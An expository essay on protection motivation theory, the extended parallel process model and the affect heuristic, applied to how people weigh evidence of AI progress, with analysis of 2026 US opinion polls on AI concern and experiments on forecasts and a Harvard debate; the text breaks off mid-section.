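# How people judge the threat from AI progress, and when they discount it

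## How people respond to a threat

Threat appraisal is a person's judgement of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly through health warnings, to learn why some smokers quit after reading about lung cancer and others keep smoking. People's responses to evidence about artificial intelligence vary in a similar way. Companies, testers and journalists keep publishing capability evidence, meaning any report, test result, demonstration or incident that bears on what AI systems can do. Some readers change their plans when they see it, while others ignore it, suspect a sales pitch, or stop following the news. Discounting evidence means giving it less weight than its face value. This can be a mistake, but some discounting is often reasonable when a company makes claims about its own product.

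The best-known account of these judgements is protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers published in 1975 and revised in 1983. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, extended it in 1992 to explain why some frightening messages backfire. Research on risk perception also covers the feelings people have about a technology before they hear any particular piece of news about it.

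### Protection motivation theory

Rogers started from the fear appeal, a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Experiments on fear appeals had given conflicting results, partly because, as a review of the theory from Newcastle University explains, researchers had not separated the components of the message. Rogers separated them. A fear appeal can carry information about how bad an event would be, how probable it is, and how well a recommended response would prevent it. The audience forms a belief to match each one:

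- Severity is how bad a person thinks the harm would be if it happened.
- Vulnerability is how likely a person thinks the harm is to affect them.
- Response efficacy is the belief that a proposed response would reduce the threat.

The 1975 version multiplies these beliefs to get motivation (severity × vulnerability × response efficacy), so motivation is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a smoker might rate the severity of lung cancer at 0.9 and the chance of getting it at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, but think quitting would do nothing. The smoker's motivation to quit would then be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.

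Rogers later tested this rule in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (1985), and it failed. Rogers gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger, varied all three components, and measured how strongly the students intended to take the recommended precaution. Their answers fitted a sum of the three components well, but not a product. If the beliefs add, the smoker above still has some motivation from severity and vulnerability. So one disbelief ("nothing I do would help") is probably not enough to explain why somebody does nothing.

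Most researchers use the 1983 revision, which *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* (Haag, Siponen and Liu, 2021) describes in detail. It has two appraisals. In threat appraisal, a person evaluates what they are already doing, such as smoking. They weigh the severity of the threat and their vulnerability to it against the rewards of continuing, such as the pleasure of a cigarette or the approval of friends who smoke. In coping appraisal, they evaluate a possible response. This includes response efficacy, the belief that the response would work, and two beliefs that Rogers added: self-efficacy and response cost. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the response. Response cost is what a person expects to lose by making it, including money, convenience and the effort of breaking a habit.

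An experiment with 153 undergraduate smokers helped add self-efficacy to protection motivation theory. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983), the smokers read made-up educational essays that varied in how probable and how serious they made the health consequences sound, how much they said quitting would help, and how able they said the reader was to control the habit. The results supported self-efficacy as a separate component, and later researchers have often found that it predicts people's intentions well.

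In the revision, people need to feel some minimum level of threat before they ask whether they can do anything about it, so the coping appraisal may never start. A warning can start the process, but so can seeing what happens to other people or having experienced a similar threat.

People sometimes respond to a threat by relieving the unpleasant emotion without addressing the danger, through avoidance, denial, wishful thinking or fatalism. Rogers called this maladaptive coping. Researchers have rarely studied it, at least in computer security. Haag and colleagues reviewed 67 papers that applied Rogers's theory in that field and found that 91% examined self-efficacy, fewer than one in ten examined the rewards of carrying on as before, and 6% examined maladaptive coping.

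### Acting on the danger or on the fear

Maddux and Rogers had also described a boomerang effect. When people cannot carry out the protective response, a more severe or more likely threat can make them feel helpless and push them further into the behaviour that the message warned against. Existing theories could explain the many studies in which more threat produced more persuasion, but they had trouble explaining the boomerang effect. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results. It builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's 1970 distinction between danger control, in which people try to reduce the threat, and fear control, in which they try to reduce their fear.

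In the model's first step, a person appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, the process stops there. Worthington's *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a poster urging students to wear ice cleats on campus. A student in Alaska reads on, but a student in Florida may agree that falls on ice kill people and still ignore the poster, because there is no ice on a Florida campus.

If the threat seems high, people ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could manage it. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger (danger control). *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of someone who accepts that they are at risk of skin cancer, knows that sunscreen helps, and plans to wear it. If either answer is no, people try to control their fear instead (fear control). In the example, the same person would decide not to think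 about skin cancer because it is too frightening. The strength of the response depends on the perceived threat, while perceived efficacy determines whether people try to control the danger or their fear.

Witte also described a critical point at which people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear. They weigh efficacy against threat, and they try to control the danger only while efficacy is greater. Someone with moderate confidence in the remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat rises from low to medium. Past the critical point, the threat suddenly looks insurmountable, and they give up on the danger and start managing their fear. Someone with no confidence in the remedy reaches that point immediately. In a later synthesis of the experiments, Witte and Allen found that people responded most defensively when a strong fear appeal came with a weak message about efficacy.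 Whether fear appeals work overall is a separate question, and much disputed.

Many real risk messages leave out the remedy, so people rely on past experience and prior beliefs to decide whether anything can be done. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. But Witte quotes a poll in which people living near two French nuclear sites mostly wanted to hear about coping, not the threat. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while about 40% wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity.

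A person who sees no threat can look the same as a person who is suppressing fear of one. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office advised about 80 million American households to test for radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. Tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded. Witte's explanation is that people thought radon was less serious than it is and believed their own homes had less of it than average, so they had no fear to suppress.

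### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

Rogers and Witte describe how people respond to a message about a hazard, but people have impressions of the hazard well before the message arrives. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues had laypeople rate many hazards on many qualities, and the ratings clustered along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread when people feel unable to control them, when they could be catastrophic and fatal, and when their risks and benefits fall on different people. They score high on unfamiliarity when they are new, can't be observed, or cause harm only after a delay. Nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology scored high on both dimensions, bicycles and home swimming pools scored low on both, and handguns scored high only on dread.

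Witte suggested that dread roughly corresponds to perceived threat, and unfamiliarity to low perceived efficacy, since people who do not understand a hazard seldom know what to do about it. Witte acknowledged that the fit is imperfect, but it offers a reason why new and dreaded technologies might produce so much avoidance and anger and so little precaution.

People's general good or bad feeling about a technology also shapes these judgements. The more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is, even though risk and benefit probably go together somewhat in reality, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that people use their general feeling about the technology to judge both its risk and its benefit, and called this shortcut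 the affect heuristic.

In one of two tests of this idea, 54 students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from cars to chemical plants. Half had about five seconds per rating, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers correlated risk ratings with benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, so hurried students relied more on their general feeling about each item.

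The other experiment is more directly relevant to news about technology. More than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, as one would expect. They also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits.

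The effect is only a tendency. About half of the passages moved the rating they were meant to move. Among those that did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, 45% of the time, stayed put 31% of the time and moved in the same direction 23% of the time. The basic pattern still seems solid. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* replicated the research in two well-powered studies with a stricter analysis and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit.

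### Two readers of one report

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, disclosed in its IPO filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Suppose two people read about this. One is a software engineer with a mortgage who maintains payment systems at a bank, and the other is a retired voter who has never programmed and uses a chatbot to draft letters.

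Before either judges how severe the threat is, they have to decide how far to believe the number. Anthropic was selling shares, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document, so it is a better source than a remark on a podcast. The voter may have only a headline to go on, such as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". That is a slightly different claim, since a company also writes plenty of code that is not part of its product.

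The engineer can ask what counts as a contribution. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that Claude's share of the code going into production was more than 80% and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (The Decoder, 2026). According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter might be real, or the two counts might measure different things, and I think it's reasonable for an engineer to ask which.

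Another problem is that the report, unlike a fear appeal, describes no harm and recommends no response, so each reader has to come up with both.

**Severity.** The engineer probably thinks of the serious harm of losing a salary if banks come to need far fewer programmers. The voter may see no harm, because it isn't obvious why it should matter who writes a company's code. A voter who has followed the subject might see an early sign of AI that builds its own successors, which could do very great harm. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that AI cannot yet do this fully autonomously, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." The engineer can discount the harm by reasoning that AI can write most of the code without doing most of an engineer's work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar earlier claim by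 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and added that even if the 90% figure were true, engineers' productivity would probably rise by much less than one might expect from it.

**Vulnerability.** The engineer has conflicting evidence. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", who edit, do the hardest parts or supervise the models. TechSpot reported a similar account of extra hiring from an Anthropic executive, alongside tens of thousands of layoffs at Block, Meta, Amazon and other firms. The engineer could also reason that a bank's thirty-year-old payment system is nothing like Anthropic's codebase. The voter has no job to lose and may stop here, like the student in Florida. Whether that is right depends on the threat, because retirement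 protects someone from unemployment but not from a loss of control over AI, and it doesn't protect their grandchildren.

**Rewards of carrying on.** The engineer may enjoy writing code by hand and be known for doing it well. The voter gets useful letters from the chatbot and an evening without worry. These rewards don't change the evidence, but they make a reassuring interpretation of it more attractive.

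**Response efficacy.** The engineer's obvious response is to learn to direct and check AI-written code. That helps if Amodei is right about supervision, but much less if AI soon does the supervising too. The voter might back a candidate who wants tighter rules on AI companies, but can doubt both that the candidate would get the rules passed and that they would work.

**Self-efficacy.** The engineer is likely to score high, having learned new tools many times before. The voter knows how to vote, but a single vote will not regulate an industry. The relevant belief here is collective efficacy, the belief that a group, such as a country, can carry out the response together. A person can be sure of their own ability to vote but have no confidence that their country will manage to regulate the industry.

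**Response cost** is what a person gives up by acting on a threat. An engineer who retrains gives up evenings and perhaps the part of the job they liked. Voting is easy unless the candidate with the AI policy belongs to a party the voter opposes.

In Witte's model, these appraisals can lead to several responses. An engineer who sees a serious threat and trusts that retraining will help signs up for a course. One who sees the same threat but thinks retraining is pointless may dismiss it all as hype and avoid the subject. The voter most likely does nothing, having never felt threatened. A more worried voter may also do nothing, but because they have no faith in politics. The affect heuristic can influence judgments in all these cases. If the voter is fond of the chatbot, the risks will tend to look small. An engineer who resents AI tools may judge them both dangerous and useless, though these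 judgments are hard to reconcile if the danger is that the tools do the engineer's job.

### Two limits

Rogers built the theory for personal health decisions that have a known remedy. By 1983 he had widened it to "any situation involving threat", and Haag and colleagues note that later statements of the theory include economic threats and threats to other people and even other species, so its scope doesn't exclude AI. But the results are less consistent outside health. Among the computer-security studies in the Newcastle University review, one found that every factor except self-efficacy predicted whether people meant to adopt anti-spyware software. Another found that only self-efficacy and response efficacy had direct effects on the intention to back up data. In a third, on safe behaviour online, severity and vulnerability did not correlate with intention. If the factors that matter differ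 between anti-spyware and backups, I doubt anyone can assume that each factor matters as much for AI as it does for smoking.

The bigger difficulty is probably that individuals have no obvious remedy. A smoker can quit and a householder can buy a radon test, but most proposals for reducing the larger risks from AI require companies or governments to act, and experts disagree about which would work. One proposed change to the model adds an ownership appraisal, in which people judge whether they are responsible for acting. It was developed with cases such as flood protection in mind, and researchers have yet to establish how well it works elsewhere.

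The other limit is that the theory cannot show whether an appraisal is accurate, because all its terms refer to what a person believes. The Florida student who ignores the ice-cleat poster and the householder who ignores the radon warning go through the same step of Witte's model, although the student is right and the householder may be badly wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside facts about the weather in Florida and the gas in the basement.

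The term "denial" presupposes that the danger is real, so using it can hide reasonable doubts. Witte also counts a feeling that the message is manipulative as a form of message rejection, alongside avoidance and denial. The engineer who suspects that Anthropic chose its figure to impress investors would fall into that category, even though the suspicion might simply come from reading the cover of the filing.

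## What surveys of concern about AI measure

Protection motivation theory explains behaviour by people's beliefs about a threat, and most evidence of their beliefs about AI comes from opinion polls. Headlines usually report these polls as levels of "concern", but the polls measure several different things. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, only about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked how people felt about a danger the interviewer had just described, while Gallup asked what came to mind without a prompt.

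Most poll questions about AI capture one or more of these:

- General feeling is a person's overall good or bad impression of AI. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.
- Severity rarely gets a question of its own. The nearest thing is a scale like the one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which runs from a "very positive" to a "very negative" impact on the US over ten years.
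- Probability is how likely a person thinks the harm is to happen at all. In a poll described by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- Vulnerability is about the person's own risk. For example, 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, as Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported.
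- Worry is an emotion, and its strength need not match a person's estimate of the odds. Quinnipiac's question about human survival belongs here.
- Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks against other concerns. Gallup's "most important problem" question measures it.

Many survey questions don't separate worry, severity and vulnerability. Gallup's question for workers covers both worry and vulnerability. On the Annenberg scale, "somewhat negative" could mean a mild harm that is certain or a terrible one that is unlikely. Threat appraisal combines severity and vulnerability, and hardly any AI poll measures the two separately, so a single headline figure rarely captures threat appraisal.

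### General feeling in 2026

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021 the figures were 37%, 18% and 45%. The comparison is not exact, because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognising speech.

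Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share jumped from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, although AI has improved greatly. The total stayed flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The flat total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped reacting to news about AI.

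Other pollsters also find more negative views than positive ones. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found this in all five of the recent US surveys it compared. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May, and 9% chose the positive answer. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. When Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

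Annenberg surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 39% expected AI's impact on the US to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and 35% expected good and bad in equal measure. Most of them had also answered four months earlier. The correlation between their two answers, which measures how stable this impression is, was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The negative share barely changed (42% in the spring, 39% in the summer). Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion about something concrete and nearby can evidently shift a lot while the general impression remains stable.

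Annenberg also asked about 13 areas, and the answers varied widely. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. The results partly fit the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who like AI will see less risk everywhere. People who used AI often were evenly split on its overall impact (29% positive, 29% negative), while people who had not used it in the past month were mostly negative (9% positive, 54% negative). But frequent users were as negative as non-users about privacy, so they seem to like AI without assuming that it is safe with their data.

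A question about the pace of AI is harder to classify. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly". People could give that answer because they fear extinction, want time to retrain, or think their children's school can't keep up. The result is best read as a general feeling that something is wrong, since it doesn't show how bad people expect the harm to be.

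Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of Americans agreed with the Ipsos survey statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Some of this regional difference may come from who answers. Ipsos polls online, and in countries where fewer people have internet access, those who do tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the rest of the population.

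### "Concerned" is not a probability

Quinnipiac's full question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The answers were 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. "Could potentially" refers only to a possibility, something can threaten human survival without ending it, and the question has no deadline. The answers therefore don't show that 73% of Americans think AI will probably kill everyone.

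Even if the question set a deadline, the answers would measure concern, which depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is. If the outcome is everyone's death, a person who puts the chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% can both reasonably be very concerned, and they would give Quinnipiac the same answer. Roser summarised the result by saying that most Americans believe "there is a risk", which is fair if a risk means any chance above zero.

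Low concern is also ambiguous. Some of the 25% who were not concerned presumably think the danger is negligible, while others may think it is real but that nothing can be done about it. In Witte's model, people who see a serious threat and no remedy try to control their fear, for example by insisting that they aren't worried.

Questions about whether extinction will happen tend to get lower percentages. The 27% in Jain's article comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Politico's poll, which Public First ran online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total,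 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% rated it above moderate.

Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27% is probably due to the difference between asking what "could" happen and what "will" happen. Politico's poll, taken in the same month as Quinnipiac's, also found far fewer people who thought the outcome close to certain. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because Quinnipiac and The Argument polled different samples, and Quinnipiac's poll came out after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents.

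The answers to Politico's poll are not probabilities either. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity might well call that a significant risk, while someone else might call the risk significant only at 50%. To get probabilities, a pollster would have to name an event and a date and ask for a number.

Questions about jobs come closer to measuring how people judge the threat, because they name an outcome and a period. In Pew's June survey, 71% said that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Most respondents predicted harm when asked what will happen, so people are not simply reluctant to predict it. But "fewer jobs" could mean anything from a slight fall in employment to mass unemployment, so the answer gives little information about how severe people expect the losses to be.

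Answers to conditional questions can also be misread as overall forecasts. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. A respondent might put the chance of such harm at 80% without safeguards and 2% with them, and be 90% sure that the safeguards will be there. Their overall estimate would then be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 10%. They could truthfully answer "very likely" and still expect the harm not to happen.

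### Middle answers and opt-in panels

A survey's answer choices can change its result as much as the wording of its questions. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% do. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer when it asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Concerned Americans outnumber excited ones by nearly six to one in Pew's figures, while pessimists outnumber optimists by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's.

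Those questions also differ in subject, so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March allows a better comparison, because the same people answered both kinds of question. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a favourable one, leaving about 28% with neither. When the same voters compared AI's benefits with its risks, 57% said the risks were greater and 34% said the benefits were, so both sides were larger and only about 9% chose neither.

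People with very different views can also give the same middle answer. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and fears that it will end civilisation could choose "equally concerned and excited", and so could someone who thinks AI is a slightly better search engine and has no strong feelings about it. The second person may be heavily discounting evidence of AI's capabilities, while the first is not discounting it at all.

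Offering "not sure" seems to matter less for questions about pace. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 16% chose "not sure" and 63% said "too quickly". That 63% is almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September, when only about 3% gave no view. But Pew found fewer people than AP-NORC did who thought the pace was about right (19%) or too slow (2%). If opinion changed little between the two polls, most people who chose "not sure" would not otherwise have said that AI is moving too fast.

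How pollsters find their respondents matters most for rare or extreme answers. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which pollsters pick phone numbers or home addresses at random and people can't volunteer. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, including people who click through the questions for a reward. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel and got a figure of 3%.

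The two kinds of sample can give fairly similar results for common opinions. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found in mid-May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, compared with 63% and 64% in the Pew and AP-NORC polls. Misleading results are a greater risk with answers like "almost certain" in Politico's poll. If Public First did not recruit its respondents at random, careless answers could account for a good part of that 17%. The poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points would not include this error, because it covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

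### People who see more risk and want more AI

A study of military AI found that people who see more risk in AI want more of it rather than less. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to an automated defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

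To measure perceived risk, the researchers asked whether AI was likely to cause widespread unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters, or threaten humanity's existence. Before collecting the data, they registered a prediction that people who saw more risk would be less supportive of military AI. They also measured perceived benefits, attitudes to military force, trust in major powers and other factors, and estimated how each was related to support for military AI, holding the others constant.

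Contrary to the prediction, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. This association is small compared with that for perceived benefits, where each extra point went with 0.45 points more support, but the estimate is precise (the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12). Perceived risk was also positively related to support for the automated system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

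Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people who think AI is dangerous also expect rival countries to build it, and conclude that their own military needs it too. The other is that the risk questions partly measure how important people think AI is. Someone who thinks AI could cause mass unemployment or threaten humanity must think that it is, or will become, very powerful, and a powerful technology is useful to an army. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

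Another possibility is that some people tend to pick high numbers on any scale, which would make unrelated answers rise together. Consistent with this, confidence in the international order also went with more support for military AI, by the same 0.10 points, although the researchers had expected it to go with less. But trust in major powers had almost no relationship with support, so this habit probably can't explain everything.

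If the power explanation is even partly right, some of the rise in perceived risk after a new AI model comes out may occur only because more people believe the evidence of AI's capabilities. These people may not have become more opposed to AI, and some may want their country to build it faster.

### Why AI ranks low

In Gallup's October results, 26% of Americans named the government as the country's most important problem, while about 1% named technology and about 1% named the environment (including climate change). Gallup has no separate category for AI. The 1% for technology probably understates how much AI matters to people, since someone who fears losing their job to it may answer "unemployment".

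Other polls before the November midterm elections also put AI well down the list of voters' concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities, and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy came first in Pew's ranking. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked far above AI. It also cited another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. So people can rank AI low as a national issue and still care when it affects the place they live.

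The Argument's poll is especially useful because it measured, in the same people, how likely they thought extinction from AI was and how important they considered AI as an issue. 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it was likely and ranked AI that high. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two therefore did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or something else.

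Jain's headline says that the 25% "don't care", but the data don't show this, because a person can care about an issue and still rank it third or fourth. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without much thought. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. In this theory's terms, those voters perceive high severity but low vulnerability. Low efficacy could produce the same answers, since voters have little reason to rank an issue highly if they think no candidate can help with it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

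Another common explanation is the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can only worry about so much at once, so a new fear pushes out an old one. On this view, Americans in the autumn of 2026 were too worried about a war and their household bills to worry about AI as well.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea, because a frightening new danger arrived suddenly while climate change remained as serious as before. In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that people paid less attention to climate change as attention to COVID-19 grew, which suggests that attention is limited. Worry does not seem to be limited in the same way, since people did not worry less about climate change, and those who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about climate change too.

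The AI polls fit that pattern, though they are a much weaker test. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports growing negativity about the economy and the conflict with Iran among 5,062 adults surveyed between 28 September and 4 October. Quinnipiac published its 73% figure that same week, so these other troubles had not used up people's capacity to worry about AI. But nobody knows how high the figure would have been in a calmer year.

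Ranking questions also limit how many problems people can name. Someone allowed only one or two may drop AI when a war starts, even if they are as worried about it as before. A fall in AI's ranking after a war or a jump in prices is therefore poor evidence that people have begun to discount the threat. Asking the same people, before and after, how likely they think a particular harm is and how bad it would be would give better evidence.

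## How forecasts, demonstrations and incidents change minds

A poll can show that people are worried about AI, but not what made them worried. To find out, researchers have to show people evidence of what AI can do, then compare their answers before and after, or compare them with similar people who didn't see it. Only a few researchers have done this, and they used different audiences and questions, so nobody can rank forecasts, arguments and incidents by the size of their effects.

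### Forecasts with a date

Warnings about AI often include a date. An early date should frighten people more than a distant one, because the harm is more likely to come during their working lives. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts thought AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The passages said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and said which policies they supported.

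UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news story, gives a confusing account of the results. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 passage significantly raised worry about job loss. The paper's abstract, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), is clearer. Pooled together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any policy. Bringing the date closer generally did not increase concern about job loss, and it did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. With roughly 600 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect of the date, but probably not a large one.

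ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one, but a significant effect in only the 2060 group doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that worry rose by 4 points in the 2060 group and by 3 points in the 2026 group, and that a rise had to exceed 3.5 points to be significant. Only the 2060 forecast would have a significant effect, although the two groups were almost the same.

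Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. That is plausible, because anyone in 2024 had good reason to doubt that AI would replace nurses and teachers within two years. But they did not measure credibility, and other evidence only partly supports the idea. According to ScienceBlog, the worry was about losing a job within the next decade. If so, a person who fully believed the 2060 date should have become less worried, not more. Perhaps people believed the general claim that AI will replace many kinds of workers, and the 2060 passage made that claim without a date that made them doubt it.

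Many Americans may not have found the earlier dates so strange, either. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that people surveyed in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, within five years. A forecast of 2030 would have been later than they expected. However, people may picture AGI as a very good chatbot rather than something that could do a nurse's job. A proper test would ask readers how believable they found each forecast and check whether those who believed the 2026 date became more worried.

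The earliest of the three dates, 2026, has since arrived. AI has become far more capable but has not replaced teachers and nurses, so people who dismissed the 2026 forecast were right. We can't infer from their scepticism whether 2030 is also too early. More Americans told Pew in 2026 than in 2024 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, so if Menon and Zhang repeated the experiment now, more of their participants would expect job losses before reading anything.

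*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a newer experiment scheduled for 16–27 June 2026, may give a better answer. The plan was to show each participant one of three videos at random and measure their expectations about work and their support for regulation. The experiment would also record whether participants opted in to "upskilling", which would show whether a changed belief leads to action. The registration does not report any results.

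### An evening of argument

People can judge the reasons in an argument for themselves, whereas with a forecast they have to trust someone's conclusion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

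For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

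Saying that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. The median can jump to the next range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer as before.

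The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

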